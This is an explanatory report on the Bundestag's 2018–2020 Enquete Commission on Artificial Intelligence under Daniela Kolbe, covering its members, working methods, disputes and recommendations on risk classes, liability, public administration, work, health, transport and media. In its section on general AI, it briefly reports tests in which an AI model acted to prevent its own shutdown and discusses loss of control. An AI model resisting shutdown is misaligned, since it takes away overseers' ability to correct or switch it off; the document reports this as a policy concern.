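# Daniela Kolbe and the German Bundestag's Enquete Commission on Artificial Intelligence

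## What was the Bundestag's AI commission, and who was its chair?

The Enquete Commission on Artificial Intelligence was a temporary body of the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, which calls such a body a "Study Commission" in English. Daniela Kolbe, a physicist and Social Democratic (SPD) member of parliament from Leipzig, chaired the commission. It had 38 members, half of them members of parliament and half outside experts. Between September 2018 and October 2020, they studied how AI was changing the economy, the state and everyday life, and wrote recommendations for lawmakers. Their final report, printed paper 19/23700, runs to about 800 pages.

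The members never settled on a definition of AI. According to the Bundestag's English summary of the report (2020), they preferred to clarify the term, which critics in their meetings repeatedly called awkward and emotionally charged. They wrote mainly about learning systems, whose behaviour comes from training on data, and weak AI, which handles only limited tasks. Two of the members, Schröder and Röspel (2020), later compiled extracts from the report for trade unionists. These include the commission's forecast, published two years before ChatGPT appeared, that systems close to human ability were very unlikely in the short or medium term.

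### What an Enquete Commission is

*Enquête* is French for "inquiry". The Bundestag's *Schlaue Computer* (2018), a supplement in simplified German, defines an Enquete commission as a group of experts that examines one topic and gives tips on how to deal with it. Parliament uses such commissions for questions too broad for a single bill or committee. Under the rules of procedure in force in 2018, the Bundestag could set up a commission by resolution, and had to do so if a quarter of its members demanded one. The parliamentary groups (the parties' organisations in the Bundestag) then agreed on the members, and the president of the Bundestag appointed them. If the groups could not agree, each named members in proportion to its size.

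Expert members have the same right to speak and vote in the commission as the politicians and can sign dissenting opinions, whereas experts at an ordinary committee hearing only give evidence. But each expert member owes their seat to a parliamentary group, which raises a question about their independence. Burchardt, Kurz and Ullrich (2019, *Künstliche Intelligenz*) discussed this question on a conference panel the day after the commission's first meeting. Aljoscha Burchardt, a computational linguist and one of the new expert members, said that the liberal FDP had proposed him, but that he belonged to no party and answered only to himself. Constanze Kurz, a computer scientist who had sat on an earlier Enquete Commission, agreed that experts are formally independent.

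Members still split into camps when they voted on the text. The Bundestag summary lists one dissenting opinion, on the use of data, as that of the CDU/CSU group, the Christian Democrats and their Bavarian sister party. Eight members of parliament and six expert members signed the opinion.

The commission's recommendations are not binding, and the federal government has no duty to act on them. The commission hands its report to the Bundestag, which debates it. A recommendation becomes law only if the government, members of the Bundestag or the Bundesrat (the chamber of the federal states) introduce a bill and parliament passes it. The government also had its own advisers at the time, including the Data Ethics Commission, which proposed risk classes for AI in 2019.

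### The resolution of June 2018

The governing coalition of CDU/CSU and SPD announced a motion for a commission on AI's "social responsibility and economic potential" in a May 2018 paper on the website of the Bavarian CSU's Bundestag members (CSU-Landesgruppe, 2018). The coalition wanted a vote before the summer break. By June the title had been expanded to "Social Responsibility and Economic, Social and Ecological Potential", and the FDP and the Left Party (Die Linke) had joined in sponsoring the motion, printed paper 19/2978.

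The Bundestag's *Plenarprotokoll 19/42* (2018), the transcript of the debate, gives the positions of the other two groups. Anna Christmann announced that the Greens would vote in favour because cross-party talks had produced a broad mandate that included social and ecological risks. The right-wing AfD also welcomed the commission, but its speaker Marc Jongen complained that nobody had asked the group to co-sign. Tankred Schipanski of the CDU replied that all groups had been asked and that he could not say why the AfD had declined.

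The Bundestag set up the commission on Thursday 28 June 2018, although the official English summary gives the date as 26 June. The debate took place on 28 June, and in a press release of that day, the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Künstliche Intelligenz ist was wir daraus machen* (2018), Sören Bartol wrote that the Bundestag had set up the commission "today". The error probably comes from the date on the motion. The next paper in the series, the Bundestag's *Einsetzung einer Enquete-Kommission „Berufliche Bildung in der digitalen Arbeitswelt“* (2018), is a motion by the same four groups for a commission on vocational training and is dated 26 June.

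The commission's mandate was to examine AI's present and future effects on different areas of society, starting from a common understanding of the technology. Its members were then to draw up "concrete proposals" for political decision-makers and identify what the state needed to do at national, European and international level. *Umsetzung der Handlungsempfehlungen aus der ersten Halbzeit der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz*, a written question to the government by Christmann, Gehring and colleagues from March 2020, quotes the founding resolution on this second task.

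### Daniela Kolbe and the office of chair

Kolbe, born in 1980 in Schleiz in what was then East Germany, studied physics in Leipzig. She sat in the Bundestag from 2009 to 2021, serving first on the internal affairs committee and from 2014 on the committee for labour and social affairs. The AI commission was the second Enquete commission she chaired, after one on growth, prosperity and quality of life from 2011 to 2013. In the AI commission's founding debate, she admitted that she liked the format. In autumn 2019, about halfway through the commission's work, she announced that she would not stand for parliament again. After leaving the Bundestag, she became deputy chair of the Saxon district of the DGB, the German trade union confederation.

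The chair of an Enquete Commission prepares and runs its meetings and speaks for it in public, but does not decide what it recommends. Kolbe had one of 38 votes. According to Burchardt and colleagues, one spokesperson from each party met to set the rough direction before the full commission met. René Röspel, who also chaired the project group on work, education and research, was the SPD's spokesman, so he rather than Kolbe represented their party in these negotiations. Kolbe's own views have to come from her speeches and interviews, since a passage in the report is evidence of what a majority of the members accepted.

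### The members

The commission met for the first time on 27 September 2018. The SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Bundestag setzt Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz ein* (2018) records that Bundestag president Wolfgang Schäuble attended. Parliamentary television broadcast the session, which consisted mostly of 38 people introducing themselves. Burchardt called them a thoroughly mixed bunch, with politicians who had backgrounds in business, law or theology, and experts who leaned towards technology, though some came from civil society.

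Burchardt came from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), as did Antonio Krüger. Alexander Filipović was a media ethicist at the Munich School of Philosophy. Susanne Dehmel of Bitkom, the digital industry association, and Sebastian Wieczorek of the software company SAP came from business. Lothar Schröder sat on the commission for the trade unions and was also on the national executive of ver.di, the big services union, until September 2019.

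Schröder openly had ver.di's interests in mind. After the report came out, he gave each of the union's 21 demands on AI a traffic-light rating. In the overview that Schröder and Röspel printed, 15 are green for agreement, four are yellow and two are red. The red ones are state-funded part-time work for training and the protection of whistleblowers. The employers' side was also content. Achim Berg, president of Bitkom (2020), praised the report as a reference work of lasting value. Both verdicts come from organisations with people on the commission. Approval from both sides may mean that the report is a fair compromise, or that its wording is loose enough for each side to accept.

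### How the commission worked

The commission's members did not know at first how to divide the subject. They could split it by ministry, technology or field of use, and they left the choice to a closed retreat in October 2018. They chose fields of use and formed six project groups, with three groups working in each of two phases.

| Phase | Project groups | Interim summaries |
|---|---|---|
| First | Business; government; health | 18 December 2019 |
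| Second | Work, education and research; mobility; media | 25 September 2020 |

The government group found its field so wide that it split again into three working groups, on public administration, on smart cities and open data, and on security. Each project group described the current state of AI in its field, listed the challenges and drafted recommendations. The full commission then covered the themes common to all fields, such as data, law and ethics, in a general report at the front. Schröder and Röspel count 94 meetings of the full commission and its project groups in two years.

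In a footnote to the Bundestag's *Projektgruppe „KI und Wirtschaft“* (2019), the first-phase summary on business, a dissenting minority argues that AI deserves public support only if it serves the common good. In March 2020, Christmann and colleagues put 30 questions to the government about the first three interim summaries, asking which recommendations it had examined and which it was already carrying out. They argued that AI was moving too fast for the government to wait for the final report.

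The pandemic disrupted the second phase. Project groups met by video conference, and the full commission met online or in hybrid sessions. The members had to cancel their planned focus groups and a trip to Russia and Finland. They also added a chapter on AI and the coronavirus to the general report. In spring 2020 they opened an online platform where citizens could discuss AI with each other and with commission members, and on 28 September 2020 they presented their findings in a livestream and took questions from viewers.

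The final report, which the Bundestag published on 28 October 2020, contains 71 dissenting opinions, roughly one for every eleven pages, and 6 replies to them. The number is a poor measure of how deeply members disagreed, since a dissenting opinion may reject a whole chapter or only qualify a passage. But even the short summary at the front has a footnote with the CDU/CSU's objection on data. On the day of publication, Röspel wrote in the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Künstliche Intelligenz ist die nächste Stufe der Digitalisierung* (2020) that the 38 members had debated, analysed and "sometimes also argued".

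### Criticism of the method

The main complaint was that the commission would meet behind closed doors. In the founding debate, Christmann called this a mistake because people who are supposed to trust a technology need to hear the argument about it. Her colleague Dieter Janecek pointed to France, where the mathematician and politician Cédric Villani had taken the subject to more than 200 local events. The AfD's Jongen sided with the Greens on this one point, at least for the debates on ethics.

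Burchardt, who said he often agreed with the Greens, defended closed sessions. He argued that politicians must sometimes be able to reveal their positions in private, and that a scientist must be able to say something without his boss watching on television. He suggested opening every so many meetings to the public, and compared the rest to Coca-Cola working out its marketing strategy in private. Kurz doubted that one should compare a parliament with a soft-drinks company. Her objection was reasonable, since the commission was preparing advice on public law, but Burchardt's concern was also serious, because people compromise more easily when nobody is filming. The commission later became partially open by putting invited experts' presentations online and adding the platform and the livestream. Most of these changes came only in the last year of its work.

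Martin Hebner of the AfD thought the commission came too late. He asked in the debate what it still meant to define by 2020, when companies were already using AI. Nadine Schön of the CDU answered that parliament's job was to set the conditions, not to tell firms how to organise their work. Christmann worried that the government would use the commission as cover for putting off its own projects. Schipanski assured her that this work would continue in parallel. It did, but this created another problem because the government had scheduled its national AI strategy for autumn 2018, when the commission had barely begun to meet.

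### Two comparisons

The Bundestag had used a more open model for its earlier commission on the internet and digital society (Enquete-Kommission „Internet und digitale Gesellschaft“), which ran from 2010 to 2013. This "Internet Enquete" also had equal numbers of politicians and experts, 17 of each. It streamed its meetings and let citizens submit and rate proposals online, as a kind of eighteenth expert. In the foreword to its final report, the commission contrasted this with the usual practice, in which a commission works largely unobserved and sums up at the end. The AI commission partly returned to that older practice. However, openness had not given the Internet Enquete much influence. The non-attached member Mario Mieruch told the Bundestag in 2018 that the experts involved were still complaining that almost none of their proposals had led to political decisions, and Christmann and colleagues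 wrote in 2020 that, to their knowledge, the government had never taken up the recommendations.

The House of Lords, Britain's unelected upper chamber, set up a smaller body. Its Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence had 13 members, all of them peers, and was chaired by the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones. Outside experts gave evidence but had no vote on the text. The committee began work in summer 2017 and published its report, *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?*, in April 2018, before the Bundestag had voted to set up its own commission. By convention the British government answers such reports in writing, and it did so that June. The German procedure takes longer and doesn't guarantee a government response, but it lets scientists, managers and trade unionists help draft the report.

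In *Künstliche Intelligenz parlamentarisch (mit)gestalten* (2021), Vater and Geitz compared the main topics and presentation of results in 40 years of Enquete reports on new information technologies, including AI. They found that recent reports give members of parliament fewer concrete recommendations than earlier ones (the German phrase can also mean less specific recommendations), and so put less emphasis on parliament's role in shaping technology. One possible reason is that the recommendations are not addressed to parliament alone. In *Enquete-Kommission KI veröffentlicht Ergebnisse*, the CDU member Andreas Steier lists the federal government and the states as addressees alongside the Bundestag. Members of the Bundestag have little to vote on when, for instance, the commission urges the federal government and the states to work together more closely on broadband.

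## How did the commission propose to deal with the risks of AI?

The commission wanted special duties only for uses of AI that could do serious harm, and wanted the authorities that already supervise each sector to enforce them. Its members meant this advice for the AI systems of 2020 and those they expected within the next few years. Most of it is in the general report.

### Why the commission left out general AI

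The commission concentrated on weak AI because it thought systems close to human ability were very unlikely to appear soon. The members wrote in the final report (p. 50, in extracts compiled by Schröder and Röspel) that no existing system comes anywhere near human abilities and that scientists disagree about how near such systems can come. Plattform Lernende Systeme (2025), a German expert network, traces the term "weak AI" to the 1980s, when people began to contrast it with strong AI, which would reproduce or simulate human intelligence in full. In their ethics chapter, the members warned that words such as "learning" and "judging" are metaphors when applied to weak AI, and that nobody should expect from a machine what they would expect from a human who learns or judges.

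This choice left out the risks of much more capable systems, above all loss of control, where people can no longer correct an AI system or switch it off. The Bundestag summary has no recommendation on the subject. It lists three of the 71 dissenting opinions, and these concern data, business and work, and people and society. The closest thing to a position is Schröder's green rating for ver.di's demand that AI must be transparent and provably controllable at all times. This principle is sound but gives lawmakers no guidance on systems that resist control.

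The forecast has not held up well, because general-purpose AI models in late 2026 match or beat specialists in much of mathematics and programming. One can no longer say that no system comes near human abilities. How close these models are to artificial general intelligence (AGI) depends on the definition, and Plattform Lernende Systeme complains that people use the term with very different meanings. But German industry has changed its outlook. Bitkom, the association that had praised the commission's report, published *AGI Preparedness zur nationalen Priorität machen* (2026), which calls AGI plausible between 2030 and 2040 or even earlier and judges Germany insufficiently prepared. Loss of control has also come up in parliament. In July 2025, the federal government answered a parliamentary question that cited tests in which an AI model acted to prevent its own shutdown (Bundesregierung 2025).

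The members could not have known about such tests in 2020, and many researchers would have agreed with their forecast. But they were wrong to treat "very unlikely" as a reason to leave the subject out. They had just written that scientists disagreed about how far AI could go, and their 800-page report had room for a few pages on what to do if the forecast proved wrong.

### Duties that depend on the use

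Chapter 4 of the general report, on risk, starts from the European Commission's White Paper on AI, a discussion paper of February 2020. The members wanted Germany to press for the White Paper to become a uniform EU strategy on both general and sector-specific risks of AI. They named certification, approval procedures and voluntary commitments by companies as possible instruments. These range widely in strictness, from approval procedures, which prevent a company from selling its product until an authority agrees, to voluntary commitments, under which companies mostly supervise themselves. The members also wanted companies and public authorities to develop practical methods of risk management and turn them into standards.

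The commission warned against treating all AI systems as suspect. It said lawmakers should impose requirements only on high-risk applications, and should justify any demand for transparency by the system's criticality in the particular use. It reasoned that criticality can be fully assessed only from the individual context and environment of use. Hoffmann (2022) quotes this reasoning and builds her own method of "AI context analysis" on it.

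Heesen, Müller-Quade and Wrobel, in *Kritikalität von KI-Systemen in ihren jeweiligen Anwendungskontexten*, explain how one might assess an AI system's criticality. A system is more critical the more it could harm people or other important legal interests, and the less room the people affected have to choose and act for themselves.

Under the commission's approach, the same learning system would face different demands depending on the criticality of its use. Suppose a music service uses the system to predict which songs its customers will like. If a prediction is wrong, the listener can skip the song, and anyone who dislikes the recommendations can ignore them or cancel the subscription. The service would have few duties specific to AI. Now suppose a welfare office retrains the system on its own files to predict which applicants most need a benefit. A wrong prediction could leave a family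 unable to pay the rent, and the family can't apply to a different office. The criticality is far higher, so the welfare office would have to meet much stricter demands.

Heesen and colleagues support the concept but admit that it simplifies a great deal and that possible damage is hard to foresee, partly because some systems continue to learn while in use. An assessment made when the office introduced its system may no longer be correct a year later.

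The commission wanted to build on existing supervision. It proposed that lawmakers review the rules for each sector and extend them where AI creates additional risks in a specific use. Authorities with experience in the sector would then enforce the rules. An agency that approves medical devices, for example, already knows how a faulty device can injure a patient. But each agency would also need people who understand AI, and the approach depends on knowing what a system is for. That was a fair assumption for the weak AI of 2020, but it fits general-purpose models poorly, because the same model may draft a medical letter and assess a loan application.

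### The dispute over risk classes

The government's Data Ethics Commission (Datenethikkommission) began on 18 July 2018, three weeks after the Bundestag voted to set up the Enquete Commission. It had one year to develop ethical standards. The two bodies exchanged views, according to FIfF, a German association of computer professionals.

The Data Ethics Commission presented its report in October 2019. The report has 240 pages and 75 recommendations (Science Media Center, *Abschlussbericht der Datenethikkommission*, 2019). The best-known recommendation was to sort algorithms into five levels by their potential for harm, with different measures for each level. At the fifth level, where the potential for harm is unacceptable, the state would ban applications wholly or in part.

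According to the Bundestag summary, the Enquete Commission's members disagreed about whether lawmakers should adopt this "general and ex ante categorisation", meaning one set of classes for all fields, fixed in advance. They did not dispute the underlying concept of criticality, which both bodies used.

The commission's own account of criticality supports an argument against fixed classes. If a system's danger can be judged only from the individual use, classes written in advance will include some harmless uses and miss some dangerous ones. Companies would then pay to meet duties that protect nobody. The argument for fixed classes is that people need protection before the damage occurs. Heesen and colleagues argue that people harmed by an AI system often lack the knowledge and money to do anything about it afterwards. Developers can also plan better with a published list of classes than with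 a case-by-case judgment that may come after the product is finished.

In *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act*, Hauer, Krafft and colleagues (2023) describe a commission meeting in February 2020 where two of them argued for regulating AI systems. Others objected strongly that any regulation would probably go too far. Neither side could say how many German systems regulation would affect.

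They later tried to find out, using the EU's 2021 draft AI Act, which also had risk classes. They started with a database of 760 German AI projects and removed entries too vague to classify. Two computer scientists and a legal scholar then classified each remaining project independently and discussed their differences. Only about 30% of the systems fell under the draft's rules. The sample was not representative, because companies and individuals had entered their own projects, but the result weakens the claim that risk classes would burden the whole field.

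However, the study also partly supports the opponents. The reviewers often could not tell whether a provision applied. Only the computer scientists recognised some of the high-risk cases, and only the legal scholar recognised others. The team could not classify a system without knowing its use, so it also discarded entries that described a technology without naming an application.

The two positions were closer than they appeared in the dispute. The commission wanted to limit requirements to high-risk applications, so somebody has to decide which applications those are. A law that does so creates two classes. The project group on business even suggested an international classification for AI products, modelled on the energy labels on fridges and washing machines. Such a label would inform buyers without imposing legal duties, but it would also put products into categories before anyone used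 them.

### Liability and data protection

The members stressed that existing law applied to AI. A company that uses an AI system has to observe data protection law, the Civil Code, competition law and copyright, and often special rules such as those on medical devices or road traffic.

The members reached a similar conclusion on liability. They thought the existing system was fundamentally suited to compensating people for damage from AI systems, and saw no urgent need for new provisions. But an injured person normally has to prove what caused the damage, and the members wrote that humans often find the behaviour of AI systems hard to follow. They therefore proposed technical standards that make a system's processes traceable, so that a claimant can prove what happened. This makes their advice less conservative than it first appears, because the right to compensation is hard to use without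 evidence.

Another solution some lawyers have proposed is to give AI systems their own legal status so that a claimant could sue the system itself. The summary contains no such proposal. In the ethics chapter, the members wrote that only a human can bear responsibility. This moral statement does not settle the legal question, but it is hard to reconcile with treating software as a legal person. Schröder also gave a green rating to ver.di's demand that nobody misuse AI to conceal human responsibility.

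The commission wanted to keep the balance between privacy and innovation in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It was often unclear how the regulation applied to learning systems, and the members wanted to settle some of these questions through industry codes of conduct and certification. They proposed that these voluntary commitments be evaluated after five years and that lawmakers replace them with binding rules if necessary.

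The members also wanted more data to be available for training AI. They saw that companies with little data struggle to compete with those that have a lot. Smaller companies could pool their data, but many hesitate for fear of breaking competition law. The commission therefore recommended trustworthy structures for sharing non-personal data and better methods of anonymising personal data.

Somebody who combines an anonymised health record with a postcode and a date of birth may be able to work out whose record it is. The commission's members noted that attempting this was not a criminal offence. They asked lawmakers to examine whether intentional de-anonymisation should become one, but did not recommend that it should. A badly drafted law could also punish researchers who try to reverse a data set's anonymisation to test whether it works.

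The CDU/CSU's dissenting opinion on data applies to this part of the advice. It covers the summary's chapter on data and the general report's legal recommendations, including those on the GDPR and de-anonymisation. Susanne Dehmel of the association Bitkom was one of the signatories. On the day the report came out, Bitkom called for data availability in place of data minimisation, the GDPR principle that an organisation should collect no more personal data than it needs. Its statement may go further than the dissenting opinion, but it shows why a promise to preserve the existing balance would not satisfy everyone on the commission.

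### Decisions by public authorities

The commission's members concluded that a computer may issue an administrative decision, such as a tax assessment or the refusal of a benefit, without human involvement only if a statute expressly allows it and also fixes the outcome. German law has three provisions on fully automated decisions, one each for taxes, social benefits and general administration.

Lawyers call this a bound decision. The statute typically uses words such as "must" and requires the authority to do one particular thing once certain conditions are met. If every parent of a child under three is entitled to the same monthly payment, for example, a court can check a refusal by looking at the child's age and the statute. It does not need to know how the computer reached its result, because only one result is correct.

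Other statutes give officials discretion. An official may, for example, decide whether a family in difficulty has to repay a benefit received by mistake. Two careful officials could lawfully come to different decisions about the same family, so a court has to examine the official's reasons rather than just compare the outcome with the statute. It checks whether the official considered the family's circumstances or relied on something irrelevant. Article 19(4) of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, guarantees that people can challenge any act of the state in court, but they couldn't do so effectively if the authority couldn't give its reasons.

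The commission's members ruled out opaque AI systems wherever an official has discretion or a margin of judgment. They noted that neural networks and other learning systems, unlike older expert systems, did not yet reveal the considerations behind a decision. A plausible explanation that a chatbot writes afterwards would not solve the problem, because a court needs to know which considerations actually decided the case.

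In practice, an authority is more likely to let AI advise an official, who then signs the decision. The law did not yet regulate this arrangement. The members argued that whether it needs a statutory basis depends on whether the use of AI itself burdens the citizen, which it might do by limiting the official's freedom to decide. If officials nearly always follow the recommendation, the AI is in effect making the decision, and the case for legislation is stronger. The commission did not know how often officials contradict an AI system, and it rightly asked for research first, because requiring a human signature does not protect citizens if officials never disagree with the system.

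Politicians still argue over this question. In a Bundestag motion of March 2026, the Left Party objects to a recent proposal by the government's welfare-state commission to use AI for discretionary decisions. The motion's central argument, which was already made in 2020, is that nobody may be able to trace how and why an AI system reached its result.

### Discrimination and the duty to inform

The commission wanted the AI systems that the state develops or uses to be free of discrimination. It proposed that an authority first establish whether it uses a system in an area where equal treatment is especially important, such as access to social benefits. If so, the authority should regularly check both the system's result and the final human decision.

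The second check matters because an official can reduce the effect of a system's bias or add to it. If the welfare office's system underrates applications from single mothers, a good official may correct the error, but another may overrule the system only when it favours an applicant of foreign origin. An audit of the software alone would miss both effects. The Left Party's motion cites the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, as a warning that AI can deepen existing inequalities.

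This recommendation applied only to the state. For software in general, the members observed that researchers had already learned a lot about detecting and preventing discrimination, and they wanted developers to apply these findings in their everyday work.

The duty to tell citizens that an AI system is in use also depends on whether the context is critical enough. Anyone affected by an AI-based decision should receive enough information to exercise their rights and challenge it. For example, a person who has lost a benefit needs to know which facts counted against them. For chatbots, the commission recommended a simple label in plain language. The members wanted humans to keep making personnel decisions.

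Transparency was an uncontroversial principle by then. The members cited a study of 84 documents on AI ethics, 73 of which mentioned transparency or a related idea. Only 13 mentioned dignity, and 6 mentioned solidarity. This agreement did not settle who must explain what to whom. The commission answered that question much better in its advice on administrative decisions than in its general call for transparency.

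### Autonomous weapons

The commission called on the federal government to keep working for a worldwide ban on lethal autonomous weapon systems, which can select and attack people without a human decision. The members did not propose weighing each use of these weapons separately. Schröder gave ver.di's demand for a ban a green rating.

The members also recommended an approach that would let as many states as possible take part. This makes sense because a ban has little effect if the states that build such weapons stay outside it. But those states can demand weaker terms as a condition of joining, and the summary leaves open how much the government should concede.

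## What did it recommend for work, health, transport, media and the environment?

The six project groups wrote most of the advice on individual fields. Each group's interim summary gives only the majority's position, because members could not add dissenting opinions until the final report.

### Jobs and the missing evidence

The group on work, education and research met from October 2019 to July 2020, with Kolbe as a deputy member. According to the Bundestag's summary of the group's provisional results (September 2020), 6% of German companies used AI in 2020, and another 22% were testing it or planning to. The members admitted that nobody yet had solid data on how AI was affecting work.

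In the passages that Schröder and Röspel reprinted, the members explain that existing studies relied on indirect measures, such as the spread of industrial robots, and that most data covered whole industries. Such data can show that employment in an industry rose, but not what happened to the people whose jobs disappeared.

The group looked at earlier waves of automation, which had created more jobs than they destroyed. But its members doubted that AI would follow this pattern, because it may replace cognitive work that earlier machines had not replaced. They named clerks who assess creditworthiness, lorry drivers and call-centre staff as common examples. Some people might lose their jobs while employers elsewhere could not find skilled workers.

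The members still thought Germany had a good chance of avoiding severe social disruption because its population was ageing. This is a better reason for optimism than the history of automation, since employers will have to replace many retiring workers. A 50-year-old lorry driver who loses his job would still need training to fill one of those vacancies.

### Co-determination and personnel decisions

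Employees in German companies can elect a works council. Co-determination is the council's legal right to take part in some of the employer's decisions. The employer needs the council's agreement on some matters, including technology that can monitor staff.

A works council can examine ordinary software before the employer installs it and then negotiate the terms of use. This works less well for a system that keeps learning after installation. The commission therefore wanted employees and their representatives to take part from the moment the employer defines a system's purpose, and again when the employer evaluates and develops it further. They would also have a say over the resulting workload and a right to propose training. To judge a system's effects, they would need easy access to outside experts, paid for by the employer or the state.

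Under the commission's proposal, if a warehouse introduced a system to plan its workers' routes and later used the same data to set faster targets, the works council could negotiate over the targets too. The official summary leaves open whether the council could stop them.

The commission wanted to leave personnel decisions to humans. Its members cited figures showing that 53% of working people would accept letting a computer decide autonomously in spell-checking, but only 6% would accept it in preselecting job applicants. Employers would have to tell applicants which data they use and why. They could not use data that people cannot deliberately control, which would seem to rule out analysing a tremor in an applicant's voice.

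This rule is difficult to apply to preselection. A recruiter who chooses among ten applicants has made a human decision, but the AI system may already have rejected two hundred others.

### Training and social security

The project group wanted employers to pay for training that meets their own needs, and the state to fund other programmes open to people regardless of their current job. It wanted training providers to focus more on older and low-skilled workers, and computer science to become a compulsory school subject.

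The group had too little time for social security and suggested that another body take up the subject, so the final report recommends an expert commission in the next electoral term. German social insurance depends heavily on contributions from wages, so it could lose income if AI replaces employees. In the group's vision of 2030, productivity gains from AI help to fund social insurance, and many workers get several extra days off a year as an "AI dividend". However, the commission's members did not agree on who should pay for this, and they disagreed about a levy on value creation, which would be one way to raise the money.

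The members of parliament Petra Sitte and Jessica Tatti and the expert member Florian Butollo signed the Left Party's dissenting opinion on the official summary's chapter on business and work. Tatti and Butollo had belonged to the project groups on both subjects. The chapter covers topics from start-up funding to co-determination, so the dissent does not mean that the Left Party opposed stronger works councils.

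### What the unions got

Lothar Schröder judged that the commission had met several of ver.di's demands (green), including early involvement of employees, support for works councils and a mandatory check for dangers before anyone uses an AI system. The table shows the six demands he judged to be met only in part (yellow) or not at all (red).

| ver.di's demand | Rating | Closest proposal from the commission |
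|---|---|---|
| Fair distribution of work | Yellow | Shorter working hours, in the vision of 2030 |
| Stronger social insurance, with contributions from platform operators | Yellow | A review of which platform workers need cover |
| A legal right to lifelong training | Yellow | Public programmes that do not depend on a person's current job |
| A data protection law for employees | Yellow | Support for a labour ministry index on employee data protection |
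| State-funded part-time work for training | Red | Public training programmes, without a part-time scheme |
| Protection of whistleblowers | Red | None in the official summary |

Most of these six demands would require a new law or public money, whereas several of the green ones are general aims. Schröder gave a green rating to the demand that AI create more jobs than it destroys, a hope the commission could share but had little evidence for. The unions did well on the collective rights of works councils and less well on rights that an individual employee could enforce in court. The lack of protection for whistleblowers matters because an employee may be the first to notice that a system treats people unfairly.

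### Business

The business group worried instead that German companies were using too little AI. It cited a study for the economics ministry in which 75% of companies called AI irrelevant to them. The Bundestag's summary of the group's results (December 2019) also compares Germany's plan to spend €3 billion of public money on AI by 2025 with the €12.8 billion planned by the Chinese city of Tianjin alone.

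The group wanted more venture capital and public contracts for start-ups, and AI trainers for smaller firms. It also proposed "regulatory sandboxes", places such as a particular hospital or motorway where researchers could test AI under looser rules. Its members disagreed about whether AI systems are neutral tools. The SPD and the Greens rejected the majority's view that protecting personal data was an obstacle for German companies.

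### Health

Many hospitals could not use AI on their records because the records were still on paper. According to the passages in Schröder and Röspel, German hospitals spent 1.5 to 1.7% of their budgets on IT, compared with about 4% in the Netherlands, Austria and Switzerland. The health group wanted Germany to reach 4%. Based on total hospital spending of €105.7 billion in 2017, this would have cost roughly €2.5 billion more a year.

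The group also wanted patients to be able to volunteer their data for research. Patients would decide how much to release and could withdraw consent later. Independent trust centres would remove each patient's name or replace it with a code before a national register, or a network of registers, made the data available to researchers.

Replacing a patient's name with a code protects privacy less than full anonymisation, but if researchers discover a sign of disease, a trust centre can trace the code and the patient's doctor can pass on the news. The group also pointed out that people who release their genetic data reveal something about their relatives. Individual consent does not solve this problem.

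Researchers also had to deal with 16 state data protection acts and 16 state hospital acts, besides federal law. The group wanted the federal government and the states to harmonise these rules quickly.

The group recommended adapting the approval procedures for medical products to new technologies, which matters most for products that continue to learn. It also suggested examining whether health insurers could pay for new products during a test phase. This would help small companies survive until they have evidence of a benefit, but insurers would sometimes pay for products that turn out not to work.

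Patients would have the right to refuse AI, provided that this did not impose disproportionate costs on the health system. That condition could become important if AI makes diagnosis much cheaper, because an insurer could argue that everyone else would have to pay for a patient's refusal.

### Transport

The mobility group wanted more test areas, ideally linked across Europe, where companies, researchers and authorities could try out new systems together. According to the Bundestag's *Projektgruppe „KI und Mobilität“ Zusammenfassung der vorläufigen Ergebnisse* (2020), the aim was to make these systems safer and bring them into regular operation sooner. In the countryside, for instance, pilot projects for public transport could become permanent services on fixed routes between transport hubs. The group also wanted more self-driving public vehicles in rural areas.

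The group called for freely available transport data in standard formats, because an app can plan a journey by bus, train and shared car only if it has data from all three operators. This would also help new companies enter the market. Operators may not want to share data with competitors, and the group wanted lawmakers to settle these conflicts. It also wanted clear rules on automated driving so that courts would rarely have to decide individual cases afterwards.

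Its advice on certification was less convincing. To avoid slowing down development, the group wanted inspectors to begin with existing standards for systems without AI. Such standards may be adequate for testing a car's brakes, but not for testing whether its software recognises a child in a carnival costume. The group also wrote that researchers had hardly begun to study how to verify and validate AI systems, and it asked for a research programme on the subject.

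### Media

Political microtargeting means collecting data about people, predicting what will appeal to them and showing each group different political advertisements. The commission wanted a law to limit the behavioural data that advertisers and platforms may use for this. It was right to include the platforms, because even when an advertiser chooses a broad audience, the platform's AI can show the advertisement only to the people most likely to react.

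The evidence on microtargeting was thin. According to the Bundestag's summary of the media group's results (September 2020), the most urgent task was to study how it affects voting. The group wanted large platforms to open their data to researchers. Its proposed limit on microtargeting was a precaution, though lawmakers could also justify it on privacy grounds alone.

The group thought it highly unlikely, on technical grounds, that automated accounts could sway a political debate, partly because they could not follow its context. Accounts that use language models now can, although that does not prove that they change votes. The group's proposals have aged better. It wanted publishers to label AI-generated texts consistently, and it wanted an independent centre to help journalists, police and companies check suspected deepfakes.

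Upload filters check content before it appears on a platform. They had become controversial because Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive requires platforms to act against unlicensed uploads. The group considered recognising part of a film in a video a largely solved problem, even if somebody has mirrored the picture. But a filter cannot reliably tell whether the uploader has a licence or is lawfully quoting the film in a review. The commission therefore wanted humans to check such cases, with AI only sorting them beforehand. Platforms should delete content automatically only if it would be unacceptable in any context.

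The proposal for a digital tax went further. Recommendation systems help platforms win a large share of the advertising market, often with content that others produced. In September 2020 the media group thought a tax might be sensible if necessary. The Bundestag's official summary of 27 October calls a tax on platforms' AI-based services a useful way to preserve media diversity.

The CDU/CSU objected in a dissenting opinion that covers the recommendations on media markets, which is the subject the tax falls under, and the summary's whole chapter on people and society. Eight members of parliament and four expert members signed it. Expert members did not always follow the parliamentary group that had chosen them, and none of the three who had sat in the media group for the CDU/CSU signed. One of the three, Alexander Filipović, had signed the CDU/CSU's dissent on data.

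### The environment

The commission hoped that AI would save energy by directing traffic and fitting wind and solar power into the grid. Pilot projects in waste management had already increased the share of recycled material. The commission recommended a study of how much CO2 AI could save in energy, industry, agriculture, housing and transport, because without one it could not compare the total savings with the electricity AI consumes.

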